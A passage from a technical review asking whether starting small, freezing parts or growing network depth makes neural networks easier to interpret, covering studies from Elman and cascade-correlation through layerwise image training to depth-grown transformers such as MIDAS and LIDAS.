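Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, repeated the first schedule with the same kind of network and similar grammars. They added constraints of meaning, such as that only dogs bark, and varied how far these applied between a clause and the noun it modified. One group of networks trained throughout on a mixture in which 75% of sentences had relative clauses. The other group started with simple sentences and worked up to that mixture. Both groups trained for 26 epochs, with 20 runs for each of six grammars.

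Starting with the full mixture gave better results overall, and starting with simple sentences was not better for any of the six grammars. The disadvantage of starting simple was particularly large for the grammar without semantic constraints, the one most like Elman's. Rohde and Plaut averaged only the best 16 of every 20 runs, which could hide occasional failures but not the regular failure Elman had described.

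The training settings explain part of the disagreement. Elman's initial weights lay between −0.001 and 0.001, whereas Rohde and Plaut's lay between −1 and 1. Rohde and Plaut also used a different learning rate, momentum (which carries part of each weight change over to the next step), and an output rule and error measure suited to probabilities. When they returned to settings close to Elman's, the networks that started with the full mixture had a squared error of 0.088, about twenty times the 0.0042 they reached with the newer settings. Elman's unrestricted network may therefore have failed because of how he trained it. Very small initial weights are a plausible cause, since they lengthen the periods when the loss barely falls, and a network stopped during one looks as if it can't learn. According to *On the effect of curriculum learning with developmental data for grammar acquisition* (2023),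 Rohde and Plaut argued that earlier studies may have stopped training such networks too soon.

The settings don't explain why Elman's schedules helped, because even with settings close to his, the networks that started simple did worse, with an error of 0.107. Comparing the published scores doesn't resolve this either. On Elman's scale, Rohde and Plaut's networks had a better cosine than his (0.929 against 0.852) but a larger error (0.285 against 0.177). Both scores compare predictions with word frequencies counted in a sample of sentences, which Rohde and Plaut showed is a poor standard. Counts from about 250,000 sentences had a cosine of 0.934 with the grammar's true probabilities, while Rohde and Plaut's networks reached 0.992.

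Rohde and Plaut did find one case in which starting simple clearly helped. Every sentence in the final training set had a relative clause, and nothing in the clause depended on the rest of the sentence, not even through number agreement. The error was 0.064 for networks that started simple and 0.105 for the others. These networks had to remember the earlier part of the sentence through a clause that gave no hints about it. In natural language, the words in between usually carry some information, and Rohde and Plaut argued that a recurrent network can use it to learn short-range patterns first and then long-range ones by itself. Similarly, full-size linear networks learn strong modes before weak ones without any schedule.

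The 1997 experiments presented sentences in stages and did not directly test a widening memory, which is closer to growing a network. Rohde and Plaut thought limited memory was unlikely to help, partly because they understood Elman to have found it less effective than simplified sentences. Elman reported that the two worked equally well, so that argument is weak. Rohde and Plaut address memory in their fuller study, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999). They conclude that neither simplified input nor limited memory is necessary, and that both hinder learning as the language becomes more like English.

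### Memory limits in transformers

Researchers have returned to the question with transformers, which have exact access to every word in their context. Much of this work belongs to the BabyLM challenge, in which participants train language models on roughly the amount of text that a child encounters. *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?* (2025) separates two ideas in Elman's work. One is that learners benefit from gradually harder input, and the other is that limited memory forces them to break language into manageable chunks. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, note that BabyLM studies found no consistent benefit from gradually harder input.

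Thamma and Heilbron tested the effect of fading memory on small transformers of about 13.7 million parameters, trained on 10 million words. They multiplied the attention paid to each earlier word by a factor that shrank with its distance. For every random seed, the networks with and without this decay had the same initial weights and saw the data in the same order. Decay that began with the most recent word raised the loss slightly, and stronger decay raised it more. When decay began only after the most recent three to seven words, the networks reached a lower loss than those without decay. They also did better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, a result that held across ten seeds.

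This limit stayed in place throughout training, so the experiment shows that restricted memory can help while the restriction lasts, but it doesn't show an effect after the restriction is lifted. Mita and colleagues (2025) came closer to Elman's design by starting with a strong limit and relaxing it until the model had perfect memory. According to Thamma and Heilbron, scores on a grammar benchmark improved, but mostly late in training, when the limit was much weaker. The early restriction may have prepared the network for those gains, or the gains may have come from the weaker limit itself.

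### Blurred images early in training

The evidence of lasting effects is stronger in image classifiers. In animals, a critical period is a stretch of early life in which poor sensory input can permanently impair a skill. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They first trained each network on blurred images, made by shrinking the 32 × 32 originals to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging them again. After a number of epochs that varied between networks, they switched to the original images for another 160 epochs, so every network had the same amount of training on clear images.

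If the training images stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on clear images. Forty epochs of blur did the most damage when they started around epoch 30, and little or none when they came late in training. Achille and colleagues found similar critical periods with other architectures, with a different optimiser and with a constant learning rate.

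Networks trained at first on upside-down images or with shuffled labels recovered quickly, with little lasting effect. Replacing the images with random noise did lasting harm, but less than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that blurring is worse because the network learns that images have no fine structure, while from noise it learns nothing about images.

A small network trained on clear images receives accurate data, even if it can represent little of it. It might still learn compromises that are hard to undo, but the blur experiments don't test that. They apply more directly to methods that increase image resolution during training, and suggest that the increase shouldn't come too late. Achille and colleagues also found that blur did more damage to deeper networks, so a network that starts shallow could be less vulnerable in its early phase.

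The damage also showed up inside the networks. Achille and colleagues measured Fisher information, which here means how much a network's output probabilities change when its weights change slightly. In a network trained on clear images, the most influential weights were in the middle layers. Training on blurred images shifted the influence to the top layer. The middle layers regained their influence if the network switched to clear images early enough, but after the critical period the switch hardly changed the distribution across layers. The early input therefore left a structural mark, though the measurement doesn't show whether any layer's computation became easier to follow.

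### When two pathways compete

Early conditions can also determine which part of a network performs a given function. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) uses an image classifier with two pathways, one for the left part of each image and one for the right, and at first blurs only the right pathway's input. It reports that critical periods in such networks depend on depth. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds critical periods even in networks without activation functions, again with stronger effects in deeper networks.

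An invented example shows how this can happen. Two pathways of two layers each receive the same signal, and the network adds their outputs to reproduce a mode of strength 1. Let *u₁* and *u₂* be their contributions. If the two layers within each pathway start with equal weights, the equation for learning a single mode becomes a pair:

τ du₁/dt = 2u₁(1 − u₁ − u₂) and τ du₂/dt = 2u₂(1 − u₁ − u₂)

Both contributions grow at the same proportional rate, so their ratio never changes. If an early deficit has held the second pathway at 0.001 while the first has reached 0.01, then after the deficit is gone the first will end at about 0.91 and the second at about 0.09. With three layers per pathway, the factor 2*u* becomes 3*u*^(4/3), so the pathway that is ahead grows at a faster proportional rate, and the second ends at only about 0.004.

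The total is 1 in both cases, so the deficit can't be detected from the final output, even though one pathway produces almost all of it. Units added to a partly trained network may, like the weaker pathway, contribute little, at least to anything that the older units can also learn. Growth could then make a function easier to locate by concentrating it in the older units, without changing what the network computes.

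### Early weight decay and warm starts

Weight decay restricts the weights rather than the input. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, varied when it applied during 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, networks that had weight decay for only the first 100 epochs or so ended with about 5% test error, the same as networks that had it throughout. When weight decay began at epoch 50, the error was about 7%, despite the 150 epochs of weight decay that followed. Applying it only during a single early window of 50 epochs worked almost as well as applying it throughout.

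The networks' weights kept changing after weight decay was switched on or off, but without a corresponding change in test accuracy. Networks ended in different regions of weight space if weight decay was switched off at epoch 25 or 50, but close together if it was switched off at epoch 75 or later. Golatkar and colleagues conclude that weight decay works by steering early training towards regions with many good solutions.

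Lifting weight decay during training is perhaps the closest parallel to staged growth among the image experiments, because it removes a constraint on the network while the data stay the same. The result supports the idea that an early constraint can affect where training ends. But weight decay acts on all the units of a full-size network, whereas growth leaves some of them out. The main outcome was also accuracy. Timing mattered much less for data augmentation (training on randomly cropped and mirrored images), so not every early condition has a lasting effect, even in these networks.

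In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019), Ash and Adams studied the after-effects of training on limited data. In a warm start, training continues from existing weights when new data arrive, instead of restarting from random ones. The warm-started networks generalised worse than networks trained from random weights. Ash and Adams link this to an imbalance in which the new examples contribute most of the gradient because the network has already fitted the old ones.

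Ash and Adams's remedy, called shrink and perturb, multiplies every weight by a factor below 1 and adds noise. In a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms, for example, halving all the weights divides every output by eight. The class with the highest score stays the same, but the predictions are less confident, so the old examples produce useful gradients again. They report that the method closes the generalisation gap efficiently.

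A function-preserving growth step is also a kind of warm start, because the larger network inherits what the smaller one learned. But the data usually stay the same, so there is no split between old and new examples to cause the imbalance. The success of shrink and perturb also shows that some after-effects of early training last only until someone deliberately disturbs the weights, so a structure that survives ordinary training after a growth step could still be fragile.

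### The only look at readable structure

Of these experiments, Elman's offers the most direct evidence on whether an early limit makes a network's internal structure easier to read. He applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, to the hidden units of a network trained in stages. One direction tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural and kept that information through a relative clause. Others separated nouns from verbs or reflected the depth of nesting. In a network trained on the full language from the start, the states were noisier and these distinctions less sharp.

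But the second network had failed to learn the task, and a network that can't handle agreement is unlikely to represent number clearly. The difference Elman saw could therefore come entirely from one network having learned the task and the other not. Rohde and Plaut's networks would make a fairer comparison, because they learned a similar language without starting small, but Rohde and Plaut examined only the networks' predictions in their 1997 paper. Comparing networks with fixed and widening memory at equal loss would separate the effect of the schedule from the effect of how well each network learned the task.

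## Does freezing each part before adding the next give parts that can be read?

After its memory widened, Elman's network could still revise everything it had learned. Freezing prevents this. If a part and everything below it stop changing, an accurate description of how the part responds to the input stays accurate however much the network grows. Whether that description is short or easy to understand depends on what the part learned before it was frozen.

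### One frozen unit at a time

Fahlman and Lebiere introduced the best-known method of this kind in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* (1990). They wanted to speed up training, which they thought was slow partly because every hidden unit has to adapt while all the others are changing too. Their longer 1991 report with the same title describes a "herd effect". Suppose a network has two subtasks to learn and any hidden unit could handle either. If one subtask produces a larger error, most units adapt to it. Once they have solved it several times over, they all switch to the other subtask, and the original error returns. The units eventually divide the work, but this can take a long time.

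If only one unit trains at a time, its problem stays fixed and it can settle into a role quickly. That might also help interpretability, because units that train separately have less reason to duplicate each other. The algorithm, cascade-correlation, works as follows:

1. Start with no hidden units and train the direct connections from inputs to outputs until the error stops falling.
2. Create a pool of candidate units with different random weights. Each candidate receives all the inputs and the activations of all existing hidden units, but doesn't yet affect the network's outputs.
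3. Train each candidate's incoming weights to maximise a score *S*, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.
4. Install the candidate with the highest score and freeze its incoming weights permanently.
5. Retrain all the weights that lead to the outputs. If the error is still too large, go back to step 2.

The score measures how closely a candidate's activation follows the error that remains:

S = Σₒ | Σₚ (Vₚ − V̄)(Eₚₒ − Ēₒ) |

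Here Vₚ is the candidate's activation on training pattern *p*, Eₚₒ is the remaining error at output *o* on that pattern, and V̄ and Ēₒ are their averages over all patterns. The inner sum is a covariance, apart from a constant factor. The absolute value gives a candidate the same score whether its activation rises or falls with the error. The direction doesn't matter because the output weight can later take whichever sign cancels the error.

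The score doesn't favour units with a single role. In an invented case with two outputs, one candidate has a covariance of 4 with the error at the first output and 0 with the error at the second, for a score of 4. Another has covariances of 3 and −2 and scores 5, so the algorithm installs it. This second unit might respond to a single feature that is relevant to both outputs, or to two unrelated features, and the score doesn't show which. Fahlman and Lebiere note that a unit can serve two purposes.

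Each new unit also forms its own layer on top of the earlier ones. In a network with two inputs and 15 hidden units, the last hidden unit has 17 incoming weights, of which 14 come from other hidden units, two from the inputs and one from a constant input. To explain what the last unit computes, an investigator would first have to explain those 14 units.

### Reading the units of a spiral classifier

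The main test was to tell which of two interlocking spirals each of 194 points belonged to, given the points' coordinates. Each spiral winds around the origin three times, so a straight line can't separate them. Cascade-correlation solved the problem in all 100 runs, using 12 to 19 hidden units and taking 1,700 epochs on average. An end-to-end network with three hidden layers of five units had needed 20,000 epochs with standard gradient descent, or 8,000 with a faster training rule, but it differed in its final architecture as well as its training schedule.

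The task has only two inputs, so Fahlman and Lebiere could draw a unit's response to every possible input as a map of the plane. They did this for a network with 12 hidden units. The first six units followed the first one and a half turns of the spirals in order, each building on the earlier ones to reach a little further around the origin. The later units were much less regular and dealt with the patches of error that remained. Only the first half of the network therefore has a simple description, although the same procedure built all of it.

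Freezing kept each unit's map the same for the rest of training, but the unit's effect on the answer could still change because Fahlman and Lebiere retrained the output weights after every addition. They found the complete network's output similar to the end-to-end network's but somewhat smoother. They didn't compare the two networks' hidden units, so it is unclear whether the growth schedule caused the orderly first half.

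### What contribution analysis found

Analysts usually looked at a network's weights or hidden activations, but both are hard to interpret in cascade-correlation networks, where many connections skip layers and go straight to the outputs. In *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz and Elman instead looked at each unit's contributions to the outputs, adapting a method Sanger proposed in 1989. A contribution is the unit's activation times the connecting weight, multiplied by −1 if the correct output is negative, so positive contributions push the output towards the right answer and negative ones push it away. For example, a unit with an activation of 0.4 and a weight of −2 contributes 0.8 when the correct output is negative.

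Shultz and Elman calculated every contribution for every training pattern and used principal component analysis to find the main ways they varied together. One task divided a square into four quadrants and required a positive output in two opposite quadrants and a negative output in the other two. Three networks each learned a different solution. In all three, two components were enough to sort the points into their quadrants, but the hidden units' roles were "interactive and distributed", with no unit dedicated to a single quadrant.

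The result was clearer in networks that had to indicate whether the sum of two digits was greater than, less than or equal to a third number. The direct connections could do the adding, and the hidden unit mainly distinguished equal from unequal. Growth by correction might produce a readable part in this way, when the existing network handles most of the problem and leaves a single kind of error for the new unit. This didn't happen with multiplication, where separating "greater than" from "less than" involved the inputs and several contributions from hidden units together.

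Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, got clearer results when they left out the sign of the correct answer and stopped rescaling the contributions to equal variance. Rescaling hides the size of the weights. If two units have the same activations but output weights of 2 and 0.02, their contributions look identical after rescaling, even though one is a hundred times larger than the other.

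In the quadrant task, three components now accounted for 96% of the variance. One separated positive from negative outputs, and the other two followed the two input coordinates. The change mattered even more for the spirals. Earlier analyses had found symmetrical patterns but couldn't show how the networks told the spirals apart. The new analysis found two components that together separated all but 11 of the 97 points on each spiral.

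The analysis found clear roles for components, which combine many contributions, rather than for individual frozen units. In one quadrant network, three hidden units all played a major part in separating positive from negative outputs. Both papers suggest that the analysis could predict which function would suffer if a particular unit were removed. Checking such a prediction would be a stronger test than a clear plot, but neither paper reports doing so. Both analysed only cascade-correlation networks, and networks trained end to end might have given equally clear components. Elman had already used principal components to interpret the hidden units of ordinary networks.

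Freezing doesn't give each unit a simple role, partly because a new unit learns whatever the others have left over. In the earlier example of greedy selection, the unit *c* was useful only because it cancelled an impurity in *d*. A unit like that has a definite function in the network, but we learn little about the problem by identifying that function.

### Units with a stated job

Two other algorithms from the same period specify what each new unit is for. Both use units that are either on or off. Marcus Frean's upstart algorithm, published in 1990, can add two units to correct one that makes mistakes. One has a strong negative weight and switches the original unit off when it is wrongly on, and the other has a strong positive weight and switches it on when it is wrongly off. If the added units make mistakes, the algorithm corrects them in the same way.

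The tiling algorithm, which Marc Mézard and Jean-Pierre Nadal published in 1989, builds a network one layer at a time. Each layer has a master unit that gives the layer's best answer. The algorithm then adds units until any two training patterns that need different answers produce different activations in the layer, so the next layer has enough information to tell them apart.

An investigator can therefore say why every unit in such a network exists, which isn't possible with cascade-correlation. But if a unit's job is, for example, to switch off an earlier unit when it is wrongly on, the investigator knows which patterns the new unit should respond to but not what they have in common. They may share nothing except that the earlier unit got them wrong, in which case the new unit could be as polysemantic as any unit in an ordinary network.

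These algorithms also combine growth with freezing. Kwok and Yeung (1993), in *Experimental analysis of input weight freezing in constructive neural networks*, separated the two by growing networks with and without frozen incoming weights on artificial classification problems. They identified drawbacks of freezing, and noted that earlier studies of cascade-correlation had found it more effective on some problems than on others. They compared the networks' performance, but analysing individual units in the same design would also show whether freezing changes what those units do.

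### Freezing whole layers

Adding units one by one is impractical for modern image classifiers. *Deep Cascade Learning* (Marquez, Hare and Niranjan, 2018) applies the idea to layers instead. It takes an architecture chosen in advance and trains it one layer at a time, starting nearest the input. Each layer trains with its own classifier attached, and the next layer takes the trained layer's output as input.

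In a thesis with the same title, Marquez (2019) explains that the layers nearest the input often receive only weak gradients in end-to-end training, because the gradient is multiplied by another factor at every layer it passes through. If each of ten layers halved it, about a thousandth would remain. Attaching a classifier directly to each layer avoids this. Every layer can then produce a prediction, so a network could stop early on easy images. Marquez reports results competitive with the state of the art after fine-tuning the whole network, but fine-tuning unfreezes the layers.

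A new layer learns to classify the images, whereas a new unit in cascade-correlation learns to correct the error left by the existing network. The new layer also receives only the previous layer's output, so it can't recover anything a frozen layer has discarded. In cascade-correlation, every hidden unit directly receives the original input.

### Do frozen layers look in the right place?

Wang and Farrahi (2023) made the most direct comparison with end-to-end training in *Cascade Learning Localises Discriminant Features in Visual Scene Classification*. They trained networks of the same architecture layer by layer and end to end, then made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's answer. They compared these maps with boxes that people had drawn around the relevant objects. For chest X-rays, medical experts had marked the abnormalities.

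The simplest saliency map shows how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a related method, uses the feature maps of a chosen layer. It weights each feature map by its average effect on the class score, adds the weighted maps together and keeps the positive part. Wang and Farrahi turned each saliency map into a highlighted region covering a fixed share of the image, so neither network could gain an advantage by highlighting more. They measured overlap as the area shared by the region and the box, divided by the total area the two cover.

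The layer-by-layer network had the greater overlap on 74% of 2,000 photographs from Pascal, an object-recognition dataset, and on 86% of 987 chest X-rays. These percentages don't measure how much greater the overlap was. Wang and Farrahi counted a map as accurate if its overlap was above 0.2, which is lenient. If the region and the box each cover a fifth of the image, only a third of the region has to lie inside the box to reach 0.2. Layer-by-layer training also did better at every layer when they used LIME, a method that hides patches of the image and measures how the prediction changes. LIME doesn't use gradients, so the advantage is unlikely to come only from how gradient-based maps work.

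The highlighted patches also differed in size. In the layer-by-layer network, they started coarse and became finer over the first three layers, while in the end-to-end network their size was more even. This steady progression could make the layers easier to tell apart and describe, but the size of the regions that affect the answer doesn't show what a layer detects in them.

Wang and Farrahi then tested whether better localisation was useful. They pre-trained a 53-layer network in stages, each covering one or more blocks of layers, and used it in an object detector. They scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP), which depends on how many predicted boxes match real objects closely enough.

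| Pre-training | mAP, overlap of at least 0.5 | mAP, averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 stages | 67.29 | 34.64 |
| 7 stages | 66.56 | 33.87 |
| 23 stages | 65.68 | 33.34 |
| End to end | 65.30 | 33.41 |

With three stages, the gain at the 0.5 threshold was about two points, well above the reported variation of about 0.3. With 23 stages, most of that gain disappeared, and the averaged score was no better than with end-to-end training. If freezing one part before adding the next were helpful in itself, more stages should have helped more. Wang and Farrahi suggest that very small stages can't learn enough on their own. A few large stages, each trained end to end, may be a better compromise.

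### What the localisation result leaves open

The two networks in the saliency comparison differed in more than their training schedule. Every layer of the cascade network trained with a classifier directly on top of it. The intermediate layers of the end-to-end network trained only to supply useful input to the layers above, and Wang and Farrahi fitted classifiers to them afterwards. It isn't surprising if a layer trained to predict an object's class by itself gives clearer evidence for that class.

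The better localisation could therefore come from having a classifier at every layer rather than from adding the layers one after another. Training all the layers of a full-size network together from the start, with a classifier at each one, would help to tell which. If that network's maps matched the boxes equally well, the result could be explained without growth or freezing.

Saliency maps can also mislead. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking them by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones. A map that explains what the network has learned should then change a lot, but some methods produced nearly the same picture, as an edge detector would. Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM, the gradient methods that Wang and Farrahi used, did change. That makes their result more credible, but a map can depend on the weights and still fail to identify the real reasons for an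 answer.

A closer match with the box isn't always a better explanation either. If a network recognises boats mainly from the water around them, an accurate map would highlight the water and overlap poorly with the box around the boat. Greater overlap might therefore mean that the network relies more on the boat, which is useful to know but doesn't show that the network is easier to understand.

Even a perfectly placed map doesn't explain the network's computation. If a map highlights a shadow on an X-ray, a doctor knows where to look, but not whether the network responded to the shadow's shape, its brightness or a scanning artefact in the same place. Locating evidence in the image is also different from locating a feature inside the network. Wang and Farrahi measured only where the evidence was in the image, and they didn't use their maps to predict the networks' mistakes on new images.

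### Clearer early layers can lose information

There is also evidence that layers trained in isolation become clearer by losing something the rest of the network needs. In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) divided a 32-layer image classifier into modules (blocks of consecutive layers). Each module trained with its own classifier, and no gradients passed between modules. All the modules were present from the start, so this isn't staged growth, but as in deep cascade learning, earlier modules don't adapt to what later ones need.

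On CIFAR-10, the test error rose with the number of modules, from 7.37% for end-to-end training to 10.30% with two modules, 16.07% with four, 21.19% with eight and 24.59% with sixteen. To find out why, Wang, Ni and colleagues fixed the trained networks and fitted a linear classifier to the activations of each layer. The early layers of the divided networks separated the classes much better than those of the end-to-end network. Later modules added little, while the end-to-end network kept improving from layer to layer and eventually overtook them.

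They also estimated how much information each layer retained, by training one network to reconstruct the image from the layer's activations and another to predict the label. In the end-to-end network, information about the image declined gradually from layer to layer, but information about the label stayed about the same. In the divided networks, both fell sharply within the first few modules. These networks' early activations made the label easier for a linear classifier to predict, but had lost some of the information a more powerful network could have used.

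An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose a label is 1 when exactly one of two features, *a* and *b*, is present, and all four combinations are equally common. A third feature, *c*, matches the label 80% of the time, with random errors. The first module can pass on only two of the three features, and is scored by how well a linear classifier predicts the label from them. The classifier can reach at most 75% accuracy with *a* and *b*, because no straight line separates the combinations labeled 1 from those labeled 0. It reaches 80% with *c* and either of the others.

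A module that trains for its own accuracy will therefore keep *c* and drop *a* or *b*. No later module can then do better than 80%, however large it is. An end-to-end network could pass on both *a* and *b* and combine them later, reaching 100%. A linear classifier would predict the label less accurately from that network's first module than from the separately trained one, even though the end-to-end module had kept everything needed to get the label right. The tiling algorithm would avoid the loss by adding units to the first layer until patterns with different labels no longer produced the same activations.

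The remedy of Wang, Ni and colleagues, called InfoPro, changes what each module learns. Let *h* be a module's output, *x* the image, *y* the label and *r* anything that affects the image but tells us nothing about the label, such as the weather in a photograph of a car. Writing I(h, x) for the information that *h* carries about *x*, the ideal loss is

L = α[−I(h, x) + β·I(h, r)]

where *r* is whichever irrelevant factor *h* carries the most information about. Minimising *L* keeps as much information about the image as possible while removing what is irrelevant. The positive numbers α and β set the balance.

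It is hard to identify everything irrelevant in an image, but the loss has an upper bound that doesn't mention *r*. Since *r* and *y* are independent and *h* depends on them only through the image, I(h, r) + I(h, y) can't exceed I(h, x). Replacing I(h, r) with I(h, x) − I(h, y) gives

L ≤ −α(1 − β)·I(h, x) − αβ·I(h, y)

Training can lower this bound by making *h* more useful for reconstructing the image and predicting the label, so each module gets a small decoder and a small classifier. Wang, Ni and colleagues report accuracy comparable to end-to-end training with at most 40% of the memory.

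InfoPro lets a module keep information that doesn't help its own classifier, because it may be useful to later modules. Its early layers may therefore look less readable than those of a greedily trained network when measured by linear separability, even if the complete network works better. So it is risky to judge interpretability by how well a single layer separates the classes.

It also suggests another possible reason why Wang and Farrahi's detection scores were lower with 23 stages than with three. Useful information can be lost at each stage, so adding stages could lose more of it. They didn't measure this loss. Their own explanation is that small stages have too little capacity to learn much, which may be part of the same problem.

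### A transformer on frozen foundations

*Growing Transformers* (Bochkov, 2025) applied freezing to language models to limit the memory needed for training. The method trains a model with a few layers, freezes them, adds new layers on top, and then trains only the new layers and the final output layer. The vectors that represent the tokens stay fixed from the beginning. In one version, they come from the visual form of Unicode characters. In the most extreme version, each token's vector is just the 16 binary digits of its identification number, repeated to fill the 1,024 coordinates of the model's input. These digits contain no information about what a token means, so the trainable layers have to learn its meaning.

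Bochkov's controlled comparison used nine-layer models with the same data, tokenizer and training recipe. The grown models gained three layers at a time. With Unicode vectors, the grown model had 105 million trainable parameters in its final stage, against 180.5 million for a model trained all at once on the same frozen vectors. The grown model's final training perplexity was 4.12, and the other model's was 3.71. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the grown model's loss was about 0.10 higher. The gap was similar with binary codes (4.16 against 3.72). Each result comes from a single run, and Bochkov describes this as a trade-off between quality and memory.

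Bochkov evaluates the models by training loss, perplexity and scores on tasks such as answering questions. None of these measures interpretability, so the experiment shows that a transformer can keep learning on top of frozen layers but not that those layers are easier to understand.

The method would suit such a test. At the end of each stage, the layers trained so far form a complete language model with its own output layer. If someone saved the output layer from each stage, they could compare the model's predictions after layers three, six and nine to see which ones each group of layers had changed. The frozen layers might discard information, as in image classifiers, but the risk may be smaller in a transformer because the residual stream could still carry some of the original token code to the new layers.

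A longer run with 16 layers would be less suitable, because its layers didn't stay fixed. Bochkov found that strict freezing could become too restrictive, and used LoRA between growth stages. LoRA leaves the original weight matrices unchanged but adds trainable matrices of limited rank to them. In the final LoRA stage, Bochkov trained additions of rank 398 across all 16 layers, then merged them into the model. After that, even the oldest layers no longer computed exactly what they had when first frozen. The finished model scored 28.92% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test where guessing would give 25%, so it may also have had little capability to explain.

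## Does growing a transformer's depth give it a more regular internal structure?

Bochkov froze each group of layers before adding the next on top. The best-studied methods for deepening a language model instead start the new layers as copies of trained ones, then keep training every layer. The finished model has the same architecture as one trained at full depth from the start, so the two are easy to compare. Grown models have a more regular structure, with similar blocks repeating through the middle of the network. It is less clear whether this regularity makes them easier to interpret, or whether it comes from growth rather than copying.

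### Which layers to copy

Progressive stacking, a 2019 method, copies the whole network and places the copy on top, so each growth step doubles the depth. Gradual stacking, from 2023, copies only the last few layers. *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues, 2024) argued that the end of the network is the wrong place to copy, because a transformer's last layers play a different role from the others, and proposed MIDAS, which copies the middle block. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) proposed LIDAS, which copies the layers around the exact middle even if they belong to two different blocks.

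Suppose a network has eight layers, in two blocks of four, and is about to gain four more. The copies are in bold:

| Rule | Layers copied | Order after the growth step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual stacking | 5–8 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 **5 6 7 8** |
| MIDAS | 1–4 | 1 2 3 4 **1 2 3 4** 5 6 7 8 |
| LIDAS | 3–6 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 **3 4 5 6** 7 8 |

With two blocks, there is no middle one, so MIDAS copies the first. MIDAS and LIDAS copy the same layers when the number of blocks is odd.

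Each copy has its own weights, which training updates without constraint. Unlike duplicated neurons, two copies of a layer receive different inputs because they are at different depths, so their weights diverge without added noise. The growth step also changes the model's outputs, because the copy acts on a residual stream that the original has already altered.

If the first four layers are labelled A, B, C and D, the first growth step gives ABCDABCD under any of the three rules. Every later step repeats four consecutive layers immediately after themselves, which preserves the pattern. A 24-layer model therefore ends up with six descendants of each original layer, always in the order ABCD. If a trained model shows a cycle of four layers, some of that cycle may come from this copying.

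### Equal loss, different abilities

Kapl and colleagues trained models with 360 million parameters on about 200 billion tokens, and models with 1.7 billion parameters on about 400 billion. At each size, the grown models and the baseline had the same final architecture, data and number of training steps. The grown models gained four layers at a time and spent longer at each successive depth. According to the published schedule, the 24-layer grown model was at full depth for about 39% of training, and training it took about 77% as much computation as training the baseline.

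| 1.7B model | Held-out loss | Maths word problems (%) | Reasoning primitives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.96 | 13.75 | 34.84 |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.07 | 40.88 |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.59 | 47.34 |

The reasoning primitives are five small artificial tasks. In two, the model continues a repeated sequence of words, and in the other three, it finds the value of a variable in a list of assignments. Random guessing would average 16%.

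The evidence for these gains is uneven. Kapl and colleagues report one training run per method at 1.7B and two at 360M. At the smaller size, changing the seed raised MIDAS from 28.18% to 34.08% on the primitives and LIDAS from 31.20% to 37.14%, while the baseline stayed near 30%. This change of about six points is as large as MIDAS's advantage at 1.7B and half as large as LIDAS's. Kapl and colleagues describe the gains as robust to the seed, but on maths problems LIDAS scored below the baseline in the second run (2.59% against 3.11%) and moved ahead only after extra training on mathematical text.

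Earlier results from Saunshi and colleagues make a fluke less likely. In their largest comparison, between models with 8 billion parameters, MIDAS scored 43.1% on maths problems and the baseline scored 34.9%, though their losses were almost the same (1.844 and 1.841). Two models that predict text equally well but differ this much on reasoning tasks probably process their input differently, which is a reason to examine their internal structure.

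### How much of the depth does useful work?

In most current transformers, each layer takes a normalised version of the residual stream as input, but the stream tends to grow from layer to layer, so an update of the same size becomes smaller relative to it. An update of length 2 is a fifth of the stream's length when that length is 10, but only a fiftieth when it is 100. Later layers in ordinary models often contribute little to the final prediction, a pattern known as the curse of depth.

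Kapl and colleagues tested whether growth changes this by taking predictions from the intermediate layers of the 1.7B models. For each layer, they trained a small adapter, called a tuned lens, that converts the residual stream at that point into the form the output layer takes as input. On one of the variable-assignment tasks, the baseline was near its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, while MIDAS and LIDAS kept improving up to the last layer. They also compared the five most likely next tokens at each layer with the final five, using 20 maths prompts. In the later layers, the grown models' lists overlapped less with the final list than the baseline's did.

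A third measure, the depth score, is the average position of the layers that influence later tokens, weighted by their influence. The researchers measure a layer's influence by deleting its contribution at earlier tokens and recording how much the predictions for later tokens change. If layers 0, 1 and 2 account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the total change, the score is 0.5. If they account for 20%, 30% and 50%, it is 1.3. At 1.7B, both grown models scored higher than the baseline on maths problems and on questions that combine several facts. The results were less clear at 360M, where only MIDAS scored higher on the questions that combine several facts.

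Kapl and colleagues also trained a control model with LN-Scaling, an architectural change designed to make later layers more useful. It multiplies the normalised input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ, so layer 4 receives half the usual signal and layer 16 a quarter. This is meant to limit how quickly the residual stream's magnitude increases across layers. In their experiments, LN-Scaling instead made later layers less useful, as the model had lower depth scores than the baseline and its predictions settled at earlier layers. When they combined LN-Scaling with growing the model in stages, the model used more of its depth again.

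The control also weakens the link between depth use and reasoning. At 1.7B, the LN-Scaling model scored 44.38% on the primitives, nearly ten points above the baseline and higher than MIDAS, but only 11.00% on maths problems. A model can evidently improve on the primitives while relying less on its later layers. The comparison may also have been unfair to LN-Scaling. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ten transformer designs in *DepthBench* and found that LN-Scaling worked best at a learning rate five times higher than the standard design's, but Kapl and colleagues list only one learning rate for each model size.

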